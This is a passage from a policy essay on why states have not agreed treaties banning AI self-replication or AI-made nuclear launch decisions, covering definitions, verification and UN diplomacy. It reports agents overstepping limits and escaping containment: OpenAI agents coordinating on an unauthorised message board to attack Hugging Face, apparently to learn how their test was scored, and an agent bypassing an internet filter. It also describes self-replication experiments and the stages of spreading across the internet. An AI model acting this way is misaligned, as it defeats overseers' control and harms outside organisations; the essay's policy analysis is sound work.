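Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers, and every night, on a schedule an engineer set months ago, it backs up a folder that happens to contain its own weights. The copy is not running, so it would not count as replication under the definitions researchers use in tests. But nobody supervises or helps with the backup, so a literal reader could say that the agent creates copies of itself autonomously.

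In the second case, a user lets a coding agent start ten helpers. These are usually new sessions on a model that the company already runs, with no new copy of the weights. The user's approval clearly covers ten helpers, but if the agent starts 200 because the job turned out to be bigger, it is less clear whether the approval still holds, or whether the number should matter.

The third agent is told to keep a website online. Without being asked, it rents a server with its employer's credit card and installs itself there. If it runs on an open-weight model, the copy is independent. If it relies on a model accessed over the internet, it has copied only the surrounding software, and the developer can still switch off both versions. Even the independent copy may be under control if the employer can see the server and cancel the rental.

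In the last case, a model designs and trains its successor while researchers choose the goals and approve each run. The Beijing red line covers this case even though the model has not copied itself, because the successor is a new system of similar or greater ability.

| Case | Beijing red line | World Economic Forum wording | Escape ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled backup | Unclear, since the approval is old and nobody assists | Forbidden if read literally | Allowed |
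| Ten approved helpers | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Unrequested copy on a rented server | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if nobody responsible can shut it down |
| Model trains its successor | Allowed while people approve and assist | Not covered | Not covered |

The table is based on reading the Beijing text as a ban on the act of self-replication. Under a stricter reading, which also bans the ability to self-replicate, the agents in the first and third cases could violate it just by having that ability.

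The escape ban produces the most sensible results, but only because it relies on the word "control". Governments would have to agree on what that word means, which they have not managed to do for nuclear weapons.

### Tests of self-replication

The first widely discussed claim that AI could already replicate itself autonomously came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". They counted a trial as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end and nobody had intervened.

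Llama replicated itself in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. Neither model refused. In one failed attempt, the system identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down the server running its own model.

OpenAI and Google had recently rated their own models at the lowest level of risk for self-replication. Pan and colleagues say they mainly followed the two companies' methods, but used software that prompted the models to plan further ahead. They also chose models that can run entirely on a local machine. A system built on one of OpenAI's models could copy only its outer software, because OpenAI keeps the weights on its own servers.

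Whether the two models crossed a red line depends on what the line forbids. They did not copy themselves without approval, because the researchers told them to do it and gave them access to everything they needed. The experiment also did not show a tendency to escape. In a second test, the system copied itself just before a shutdown, but only because the researchers had added code instructing it to. The paper's title is right only if the red line forbids the ability to self-replicate, and then only if that ability is defined fairly loosely, because the models did not have to pay for a computer or get past any security. Under that definition, one American and one Chinese company had already publicly released models that broke the ban, and neither could take them back.

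The same group later reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*).

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluates the separate skills that a system would need to spread across the internet, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing a financial service's identity checks. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 of these evaluations, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The report came out in December 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), so it does not cover the models of 2026.

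The 11 tasks cover four stages of self-replication: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, copying itself onto that hardware and staying there. A system that scores 60% on the tasks could have a much lower chance of replicating successfully, because it must complete every stage. If it had a 60% chance at each stage and the stages were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). In five separate attempts, it would have an even chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody noticed the failures.

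The true figure was probably lower. The AI Security Institute found that models did best at the early stages of self-replication and struggled to copy themselves and persist. Its tasks are also simpler than actual self-replication, and it judged that the models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

The institute defines self-replication as a model making copies of itself "without being explicitly prompted to do so", which describes a tendency, but its tasks measure skill. There is less evidence about tendency. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. A good administrator would also start more copies when a service is struggling, so this result is less alarming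 than it sounds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* treats it as more serious when an agent ignores limits on resources, disobeys an instruction not to spread or hides what it is doing.

AI abilities have kept rising since then. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, reports the first experiment to combine breaking into a computer with copying over everything a model needs to run. *The AI Risk Spectrum* had given a reason for reassurance based on the length of tasks that models could handle. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, whereas autonomous replication was thought to require completing tasks that last weeks. By May 2026, the evaluation group METR put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026).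 METR considers its measurements unreliable above that level, so it is hard to say how much of the gap remains.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. It also warned that experts would struggle to say at what level of ability governments should make safeguards mandatory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated in August that current abilities were insufficient for loss of control, relying on the February report.

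These assessments could explain why there is no treaty. A foreign ministry that read the February report could reasonably have decided that self-replication was a problem for later, whether or not it feared falling behind.

### Agents outside their limits in 2026

Waiting looked less safe after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR later found that about 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) that about 700 joined the attack. According to Common Dreams, the attack went on for days and nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm.

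Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got past the filter meant to keep it off the internet during training and asked an outside chatbot questions, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

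As far as is publicly known, none of these agents copied its own weights to another computer and ran them there. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, but apparently because OpenAI's test used that many. The malicious package did spread, but it was a small piece of code, not a copy of the model that wrote it. The agents at Hugging Face do not seem to have been trying to survive or multiply either. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them. Their attack comes closer to violating a separate Beijing red line, which forbids autonomous cyberattacks that do serious damage.

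The incidents undermine the argument that a treaty is unnecessary because developers will prevent escapes out of self-interest. OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to keep their agents contained and still failed. An agent that can break into another company and work unnoticed for days has some of the skills it would need to copy itself, and it has shown that it will go beyond what it was told to do.

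A treaty in which the United States promised to prevent self-replication would not have fixed a badly configured test. It might have helped indirectly, by obliging the government to inspect laboratories or set standards for isolating dangerous tests, but a government could do both without a treaty.

### Company promises and domestic rules

Most existing limits are promises that companies wrote for themselves. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading developers agreed to "set out thresholds at which severe risks" from a model would be intolerable unless reduced. Each company could choose its own thresholds, and the pledge did not single out self-replication.

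The companies put their thresholds into safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2024 Pan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all ranked self-replication among the gravest risks. But when OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it moved autonomous replication to a list of topics for further research and kept self-improvement among the risks it formally tracks.

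In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change shows how a promise that looks easy to keep can become hard to keep once it means stopping work. It is good evidence for a version of the race explanation, though the competitors are companies, not states, and the pledge covered development in general.

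The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. The preamble to its AI Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of serious risk, pairing the two much as the Beijing scientists did. In its code of practice, published in July 2025, the European Commission asks developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Act leaves self-replication as a risk for developers to manage and does not include it in its list of banned practices.

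A Chinese national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 that names self-replication as one way people might lose control of AI in future. The framework is non-binding guidance. Chinese researchers also test for the behaviour, as the Fudan studies and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* show.

So Europe and China are both willing to discuss self-replication. But neither these rules nor the companies' own frameworks give the United States or China any claim against the other.

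### Whether any state refused the ban

The little direct evidence of how officials reacted is favorable. After the scientists met in Beijing in 2024, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. But the meeting was informal, the account comes from the scientists' side, and the officials may have been polite to distinguished visitors without offering to negotiate.

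The Global Call's organisers say they have since talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries, and that loss of control came up in all six of their workshops. They list representatives from the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark, but none from the American or Chinese governments, whose rivalry is supposed to be the main obstacle.

In September 2026, the Finnish and Norwegian leaders called for control of frontier AI, which was the closest governments came to an initiative. The call created no obligations, so its endorsers did not ask other states to accept a binding ban on self-replication. Limits on autonomous replication were still only a suggestion in mid-November, when the Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) listed them among the controls that dangerous models might need.

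States have not agreed to this ban, but there is no sign that any state has refused it. The nuclear case has a text, a recorded vote and speeches in which governments gave their reasons. The self-replication ban was never put to states and has no comparable record, so anyone who says that rivalry defeated it has to explain how.

Rivalry may have kept states from proposing the ban. Diplomats seldom work on a text they expect the main powers to reject, and the London participants thought a rule on loss of control would depend on the United States and China. If other governments reasoned the same way, the race stopped the ban before anyone could vote on it. But they may also have thought the danger was remote, or not known what to propose. A diplomat who wanted to ban only autonomous self-replication could not have submitted the Beijing text or the Global Call's example unchanged, because both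 also cover self-improvement.

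## Redundancy, definitions and verification as causes

Rivalry may have kept both bans out of treaties, but the proposals also have problems. Governments may see no point in promising to do what they already do. They may disagree about what the promise means, or have no way to tell whether others are keeping it.

### Redundancy

A government that never intended to let a computer launch its missiles gains only reassurance from a treaty banning this, which may not justify the effort of negotiating one. If this explains why there is no treaty, officials should have been indifferent to the ban rather than hostile to it. They might mention it in a joint statement and then lose interest. They should care more once they start to doubt another state's restraint.

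Officials' behaviour mostly fits this explanation. Vaddi recalls in ChinaTalk that people working on nuclear policy asked why they had to talk about AI when they had plenty of other problems, such as how many more weapons the United States needed. The Diplomat pointed out that China had little reason to bargain for something Washington had already declared in 2022. Interest also faded after Biden and Xi agreed on their one-sentence statement. CNAS, a Washington think tank, wrote in May 2026 that China had raised AI with Trump in October 2025 as a general area for cooperation, but that no further discussions had followed.

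Scholars have neglected such bans too. In their model of arms control, Coe and Vaynman assume that a state would build the weapon without an agreement. If it would not, they say, there would be no need for a deal, and they "discard this uninteresting case", which is roughly the one that supporters of low-cost bans have in mind.

According to CNAS, the 2024 sentence took "a year of grinding diplomacy", which is evidence against redundancy because states are unlikely to put that much effort into something pointless. Perhaps Washington wanted the sentence and Beijing, which saw no benefit in it, held out for something in return. Redundancy also can't explain why six nuclear-armed states voted against resolution 80/23. They must have disliked something in it, probably one of the parts that went beyond the decision ban.

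Redundancy was a better explanation for the lack of a ban on self-replication before the incidents of July 2026 than after them. If redundancy had been the obstacle, the incidents should have made governments more interested in a formal rule. There is little sign of this apart from the Finnish and Norwegian call in September, but governments rarely start treaty talks within a few months of an accident.

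A common reply to the redundancy argument is that a treaty is meant to bind later leaders, who may be less cautious. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2025) calls it essential but insufficient for the United States to write human-in-the-loop oversight into law. But such a law, unlike a treaty, would not be a commitment to China.

A treaty might also reach states that get nuclear weapons later. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University, suggests that China and the United States encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt their principle and then take it to the UN (essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). A country that built its first few missiles in the 2030s might be more tempted by automation than any of these five, because a surprise attack could destroy its whole arsenal.

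Such a country might not sign, however. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons and are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a government that stays out of the main nuclear treaty might not care much about a narrower one on AI. But India and Pakistan have accepted human control over nuclear use, so a state can reject the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still accept that rule.

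The promise may also become less redundant. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The more software is involved in a leader's decision, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether the leader still makes it, and the more they should value a formal promise. Perry World House adds that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could shape systems that will keep changing for years.

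### What human control means

If definitions are the problem, we would expect states to agree on a phrase fairly easily and then find that they mean different things by it. We would also expect a vague phrase to obstruct a treaty more than a joint statement, because parties to a treaty can accuse each other of breaking it, while a statement mainly has to be acceptable to both sides when they issue it.

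According to the Arms Control Association, a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012 requires a human operator *in the loop* to select and authorise specific targets. An operator *on the loop* can only stop a machine that chooses and attacks targets by itself. A system with neither is fully automated.

The 2012 definition is about choosing specific targets, so it doesn't fit a nuclear launch very well. A president who approves a war plan may authorise strikes on hundreds of targets in one order without having selected any of them.

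"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's place in the process, but neither guarantees that the person can do anything useful there. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that on-the-loop supervision breaks down in real operations because speed and automation bias lead supervisors to rubber-stamp what the machine does. Someone in the loop could likewise approve whatever appears on the screen.

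*Meaningful human control* is supposed to exclude this. According to Su and colleagues, the phrase comes up mostly in talks on autonomous conventional weapons. Those talks emphasise accountability, judgement and the ability to intervene, but Su and colleagues found that states interpret these ideas very differently.

Russia's complaint that the phrase has no clear legal meaning extends to other terms. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but it opposed terms such as "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "reliability" and "explainability" on the same ground.

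Applied consistently, this objection would rule out a lot of new law, since a term often has no settled legal meaning until states write it into a treaty and start using it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which Russia is a party, doesn't define "nuclear weapon". The worry still has some basis, because the word "meaningful" could lead each government to judge how carefully the other's officers think.

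The United States and China have a similar problem with definitions, even though they share a sentence. Since 2019, experts convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security. The experts decided that each side should write its own glossary so that the other would know what it meant by its terms. Brookings first published the American and Chinese lists as the *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* in August 2024 and added the latest term in January 2026.

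Two glossaries help each side understand the other, but a treaty needs one set of definitions. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted that the Chinese and American sides had not finalised a shared glossary. It also said that the Chinese experts had begun to explain "meaningful human control" fairly concretely, while the Americans did not use the term.

China and the United States define nuclear command, control and communications differently. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, according to Su and colleagues, whereas the American definition includes the infrastructure for detecting attacks, planning, making decisions and directing forces. A rule requiring human control over "nuclear command, control and communications" might therefore cover early-warning satellites in the United States but not in China.

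In *Advancing human control of military AI*, which Brookings published in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University called for a shared US–Chinese definition of meaningful human control. He worried that the two countries would use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Jiang also proposed red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson, his American co-author at Brookings, argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

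### One sentence, two systems

Two imaginary states illustrate Jiang's worry. Both sign the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on, which affirms human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each believes that missiles will land in 20 minutes.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Who confirms the attack | Analysts, using software to sort the data | Software |
| Who prepares the options | Officers, who must include waiting | Software, which recommends one strike |
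| How long the leader has to decide | 8 minutes | 90 seconds |
| What happens if the leader does nothing | No launch | No launch |
| Who sends the order | Officers | Software |

Both states do what the sentence requires and keep their leader in the loop, since neither launches a missile without the leader's approval. But in State A three groups of people could notice a false alarm before the order goes out, while in State B only the leader could.

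Suppose each person has an 80% chance of noticing a false alarm, independently of the others. State A would then miss 0.8% of false alarms (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and State B would miss 20%, or 25 times as many. Assuming independence favors State A, because officers usually believe their analysts and leaders usually believe their officers. State B's software might also raise fewer false alarms. But the gap could easily be large, and the sentence does not address it.

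Now suppose State B changes one setting so that the strike goes ahead unless the leader cancels it within 90 seconds. The leader is then "on the loop", and the two states could disagree about whether he still controls the decision.

To rule out State B's system, a treaty would need a requirement such as "the leader must have at least five minutes" or "people must confirm the attack from a second source". But State B may have automated because it is close to its enemy and gets little warning, in which case it would be giving up something it values. The ban requires states to give up little partly because it is vague. Once negotiators make it precise enough to matter, a dispute about definitions can become one about how much automation each side may keep.

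States could avoid most of this by banning only the clear case. A treaty could say that no nuclear weapon may be launched unless a person has ordered it, which would allow everything in the table and forbid only State B's later change. The American commission that proposed such wording in 2021 used one short sentence. Problems of definition therefore seem a weak explanation for the lack of a treaty on the decision ban, and a better one for the lack of one on the human-control rule. They are a serious obstacle to a ban on self-replication, where negotiators would have to agree on what counts as a copy, whose approval counts and when an AI system is out of control.

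### The trade-off between transparency and security

During the Cold War, countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite. But a silo looks the same from orbit whether a person or a program gives the order to fire, and a software update could switch control from one to the other. At a security forum in Beijing in September 2026, Xu described the difficulty as how to regulate technologies that countries can't simply count the way they count warheads (*Harvard expert on behavioral arms control, China-US ties at Xiangshan Forum*, 2026).

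If the difficulty of verification prevents agreement, states would likely sign treaties on things they can monitor from outside and avoid treaties that need intrusive inspections. They would likely still be willing to make declarations, which nobody expects to check.

Coe and Vaynman think arms control can fail because the openness needed to prove compliance also exposes secrets. Fear of secret cheating is a common explanation, but in their view it can't be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove it is complying could let the other side look. The difficulty is that a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also show how to attack the base. Sometimes any openness great enough to catch cheats would also tempt the inspecting state to exploit what it has learned, and then no deal is possible.

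Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited their largest warships, because spies could check those limits without inspections.

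Their model also shows how much checking an agreement needs. Ignoring the discount that states apply to future gains, a state keeps its promise if

[p + m(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k.

Here p is the chance that a secret attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, and m is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the reward for keeping the agreement, which a cheater loses once exposed. G is the gain from cheating successfully, and k is the effort and resources an attempt takes. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

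With invented values of p = 0.2, S = 5 and k = 1, the condition becomes 1 + 4m ≥ 0.2G − 1. If the gain from cheating (G) is 20, the other side must detect at least 50% of attempts (m = 0.5), and if the gain is 25, at least 75%. If the gain is 10 or less, the agreement holds even with no monitoring.

A state would probably gain very little by cheating on the decision ban. If it cheated secretly, it would also lose deterrence, the main advantage claimed by supporters of automated retaliation, because a system can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. The state might still gain some speed, or some confidence that its forces would retaliate if its leaders were dead. This possibility is not entirely theoretical, since the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

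### Dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extend the trade-off to technologies with both military and civilian uses. They argue that two features matter. One is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might come across. They tested this on 24 technologies.

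| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range ballistic missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Aircraft and warships: agreements possible with limited inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements possible with intensive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: agreements nearly always fail |

They call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". Stronger monitoring would be necessary there, but it would also reveal too much.

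A self-replication ban seems to fall squarely into it. The skills that let a model copy itself are ordinary computer administration, and businesses everywhere use them. The decision ban is harder to place, since launching nuclear missiles has no civilian counterpart. An inspector would have to distinguish military software that formats an order after a person has given it from military software that gives the order. The program may be narrow, but it is surrounded by many kinds of secrets. Shanahan lists facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people as parts of the American system, and an inspector might need to understand nearly all of them.

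Spying worked for warships, but here it might make things worse. To read launch software without permission, a state would have to break into its rival's nuclear command network, and the rival could mistake this for the start of an attack. Sisson and Jiang want to restrict AI-enabled attacks on these networks partly for this reason. A malfunctioning or compromised system could start such an attack by itself, and the victim might have only minutes to decide whether it was deliberate.

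### What other states could check

Verification would be very different for the two bans.

| | Decision ban | Ban on self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence is | Military command networks | Developers' and cloud companies' servers |
| What outsiders can see without inspections | Published doctrine, exercises, perhaps staffing | Laws, published test results, incident reports |
| What inspections could expose | How to disable or evade a nuclear force | Model weights and training methods |
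| Whether a breach would reveal itself | Perhaps only in a war | Perhaps within days, if the copy attacked someone |

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 contain few ways to verify the decision ban. Sun suggests that the two countries break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and identify the risks at each one. That could produce an agreed list of points where a person must act, but neither side could confirm that the other was following it. Sun counts verification and lack of trust among the main obstacles, and thinks mutual transparency about nuclear weapons will be hard to achieve soon.

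Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that a strange operation was accidental or unauthorised. This would help in a crisis, but the government receiving the call could not use the hotline to check whether the claim was true. The experience with the existing hotline is also not encouraging. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023.

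Other states could learn more about compliance with a self-replication ban, because such a treaty would mainly oblige governments to supervise companies, and outsiders can see whether a country has passed a law and set up an inspectorate. Perry World House notes that companies' testing standards and practices are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than classified programmes. Negotiators could agree on a test for self-replication and require developers to publish the results.

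This would show that governments were trying to prevent escapes, but not that no copy had escaped, because nobody can search every server in the world. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the July attack. Investigators who found a copy of an openly released model might also struggle to establish which country it had come from.

Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that a ban should be easier to verify when civilian companies own the sites and much of the relevant information is already public. By that standard, the self-replication ban should have better prospects than the nuclear ban, despite the dead zone. But it has made less progress than the nuclear ban, which the US and China have at least supported in a sentence, so something other than verification has to explain the difference.

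### Secrecy and rivalry

A state that refuses inspections because it fears what a rival would learn is still acting out of rivalry, so a supporter of the race explanation could count this cause as part of that explanation. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the trade-off between transparency and security would not exist without a potential enemy.

The race explanation, that states fear falling behind in AI, hardly accounts for the difficulty of verifying a ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons. Launch procedures were secret long before anyone had that fear. Even if the United States and China stopped competing over AI, neither would show the other how its leader orders a nuclear strike, because their military rivalry would be enough to block inspections.

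An inspector checking compliance with a ban on AI self-replication would look at how a laboratory contains its models, and might learn how it trains them, which is what a competitor most wants to know. If Washington refused Chinese inspectors for that reason, it would be acting out of fear of losing its lead in AI. The race explanation would then be correct, even though the ban itself would require the country to give up almost nothing.

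### Treaties and declarations

The lack of verification can't easily explain why states have not made more declarations, because they already make some that no one can check. The US–Chinese understandings of September 2026 have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), which classes them as confidence-building measures, not arms control. In its account of the meeting, China also affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". Without inspections, all nine nuclear-armed states could have jointly said the same about launch decisions, and any two governments could have condemned self-replication.

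The difficulty of verification better explains the missing treaty, though a treaty doesn't need inspections while nobody gains by breaking it. With the invented numbers above, the agreement needed no monitoring while the gain from cheating stayed at 10 or less. If submarines became easy to find, or warning times shortened further, automation might become more attractive and the gain from cheating might rise. At a gain of 20, the other side would have to catch half of all attempts, and it probably couldn't do that for launch software.

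This weakens the reply to the redundancy argument. If a later leader automated the launch decision, the other parties to the treaty would have no good way to find out.

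## Precedent, forum and domestic politics as causes

A government may refuse to sign a ban even if it agrees with the full text. It may worry about what will be banned next, object to the country proposing the ban, hold out over an unrelated dispute, or doubt that its legislature would approve a treaty.

### Where a harmless ban might lead

Even a small risk of setting a precedent can outweigh the benefit of a low-cost ban. In the invented example where both sides would abstain anyway, a treaty was worth 0.05 points to each state. Suppose a government thinks that signing it would make a later treaty limiting the training of powerful models slightly more likely, and that the later treaty would leave it 20 points worse off. Signing is then not worthwhile if it raises the chance of the later treaty by more than a quarter of a percentage point, because 0.0025 × 20 = 0.05.

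Supporters of narrow bans give governments some reason to think this way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council in September 2026 that states should make narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. In the same speech he asked for systems that would let states evaluate the most advanced models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A government that dislikes the idea of such systems might also be wary of the narrow agreements.

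The United States complains more about what a text might lead to than about what it requires, and is willing to make the same promise in a form that can't easily grow into something else. We would expect both from a government that refuses an agreement because of the precedent it might set.

In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a General Assembly resolution on military AI, with more than 60 co-sponsors. It encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks, called for voluntary help to developing countries, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted in favour, Russia and North Korea voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua,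 Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained.

The following year's version went further by arranging three days of informal talks in 2026 about the Secretary-General's report, including any proposals for new norms and what to do next. This time the United States was one of the five states that voted no.

In its written explanation of the vote, the Trump administration said that the resolution "risks starting down" a path towards a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American forces. It called any attempt to decide the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty, but said it would welcome talks on military AI outside the UN.

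Three days of informal talks impose no controls, so the complaint makes sense only as an objection to the precedent. That objection had a modest basis, since a request for a report in 2024 had led to talks a year later.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, took the same line at the Security Council. In September 2025 he rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A year later he told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" and that each country should make its own rules, according to Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). Governments that worry about precedent fear this kind of drift.

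Yet between those two speeches, the same administration promised in its own national report to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The report does not commit it to further talks. So Washington seems to object to the forum a rule might come from and to what might follow from it, and hardly at all to the rule itself.

Precedent is a worse explanation for the positions of the other nuclear powers. Britain and France accepted the general resolution, which had begun to lead to further steps, but opposed the nuclear one, which set up no new process. If they had been worried about precedent, they would have had more reason to oppose the general resolution.

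The two bans would also set different precedents. A treaty on launch decisions would look like nuclear arms control, while a treaty on self-replication would be a new kind of rule about how private companies build and contain their models. Governments might need inspectors to enforce that rule, and the same inspectors could later enforce a cap on training. A government that fears global control of AI would therefore worry more about the self-replication ban, even if the narrow version would restrict hardly anyone.

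### Whether precedent is rivalry in disguise

In the example, the government would lose 20 points under the later treaty. If it would lose them because a rival would catch up, it is refusing the harmless ban out of fear of falling behind, and the race explanation is right after all.

There is some evidence for the race explanation. Kratsios called the United States "the leader in frontier superintelligence" when he argued against new global structures. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the country was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, according to the Russian technology outlet CNews, which cited Politico. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

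Other evidence points to a more general dislike of the UN. When the United States explained its rejection of talks on military AI, it also distanced itself from parts of a report on cyberspace, partly because the report mentioned gender and the UN's development goals. Neither mention seems likely to help China win a race. On the day the Assembly adopted the military AI resolution, the United States also voted against a text on preventing an arms race in space, which passed by 177 votes to 2 (United Nations record of the meeting). Rivalry might explain that vote, but the United States votes no so often that any single no vote is weaker evidence of its motives.

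If Washington were offered a verified limit that restricted China just as much, its response would show whether it only fears falling behind or objects to outside control. It should be willing to consider the limit in the first case and would refuse it in the second. Nobody has made Washington such an offer, and its statements so far would fit either motive.

### Who proposes a rule, and where

States also care who writes the rules. The votes on Mexico's resolution 80/23 suggested that nuclear-armed states dislike having outsiders regulate their arsenals. If that is the obstacle, we would expect these states to reject a statement when outsiders propose it but to make the same statement to each other or on their own.

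Several of the states that refused the resolution already had similar policies. But if the nuclear-armed states want to settle the matter among themselves, as Russia has suggested, they need a forum, and China has been reluctant.

In spring 2026 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the five nuclear powers it recognises, met in New York for the treaty's five-yearly review. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said there that the United States had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability and arms control. Britain and France later joined the United States in encouraging all five powers to take part. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), China's head of disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others and that China had "no interest"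 in such talks.

China's arsenal is smaller than the American or Russian one but has grown by about a hundred warheads a year since 2023. Talks that led to a freeze at current numbers would leave China permanently behind. This is a fairly ordinary fear of a rival, but it concerns warheads and would exist without AI.

| Forum | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| General Assembly | The United States rejects any UN control of AI, and no nuclear-armed state voted for Mexico's text |
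| Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences | Every party has to agree, and four nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty |
| Talks among the treaty's five nuclear powers | China refuses the talks that the United States has proposed |
| Direct talks between the United States and China | The other seven nuclear-armed states take no part |

Direct talks have the fewest obstacles, and they produced the 2024 sentence on human control, which supports the forum explanation. That sentence also shows that China can discuss AI and nuclear launch without discussing the size of its arsenal, so its refusal of arms talks can't be the whole reason there is no treaty. If China refused a negotiation that covered only launch decisions and explicitly excluded warhead numbers, fear for its build-up would become a much less plausible excuse.

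### The Russian resolution of November 2026

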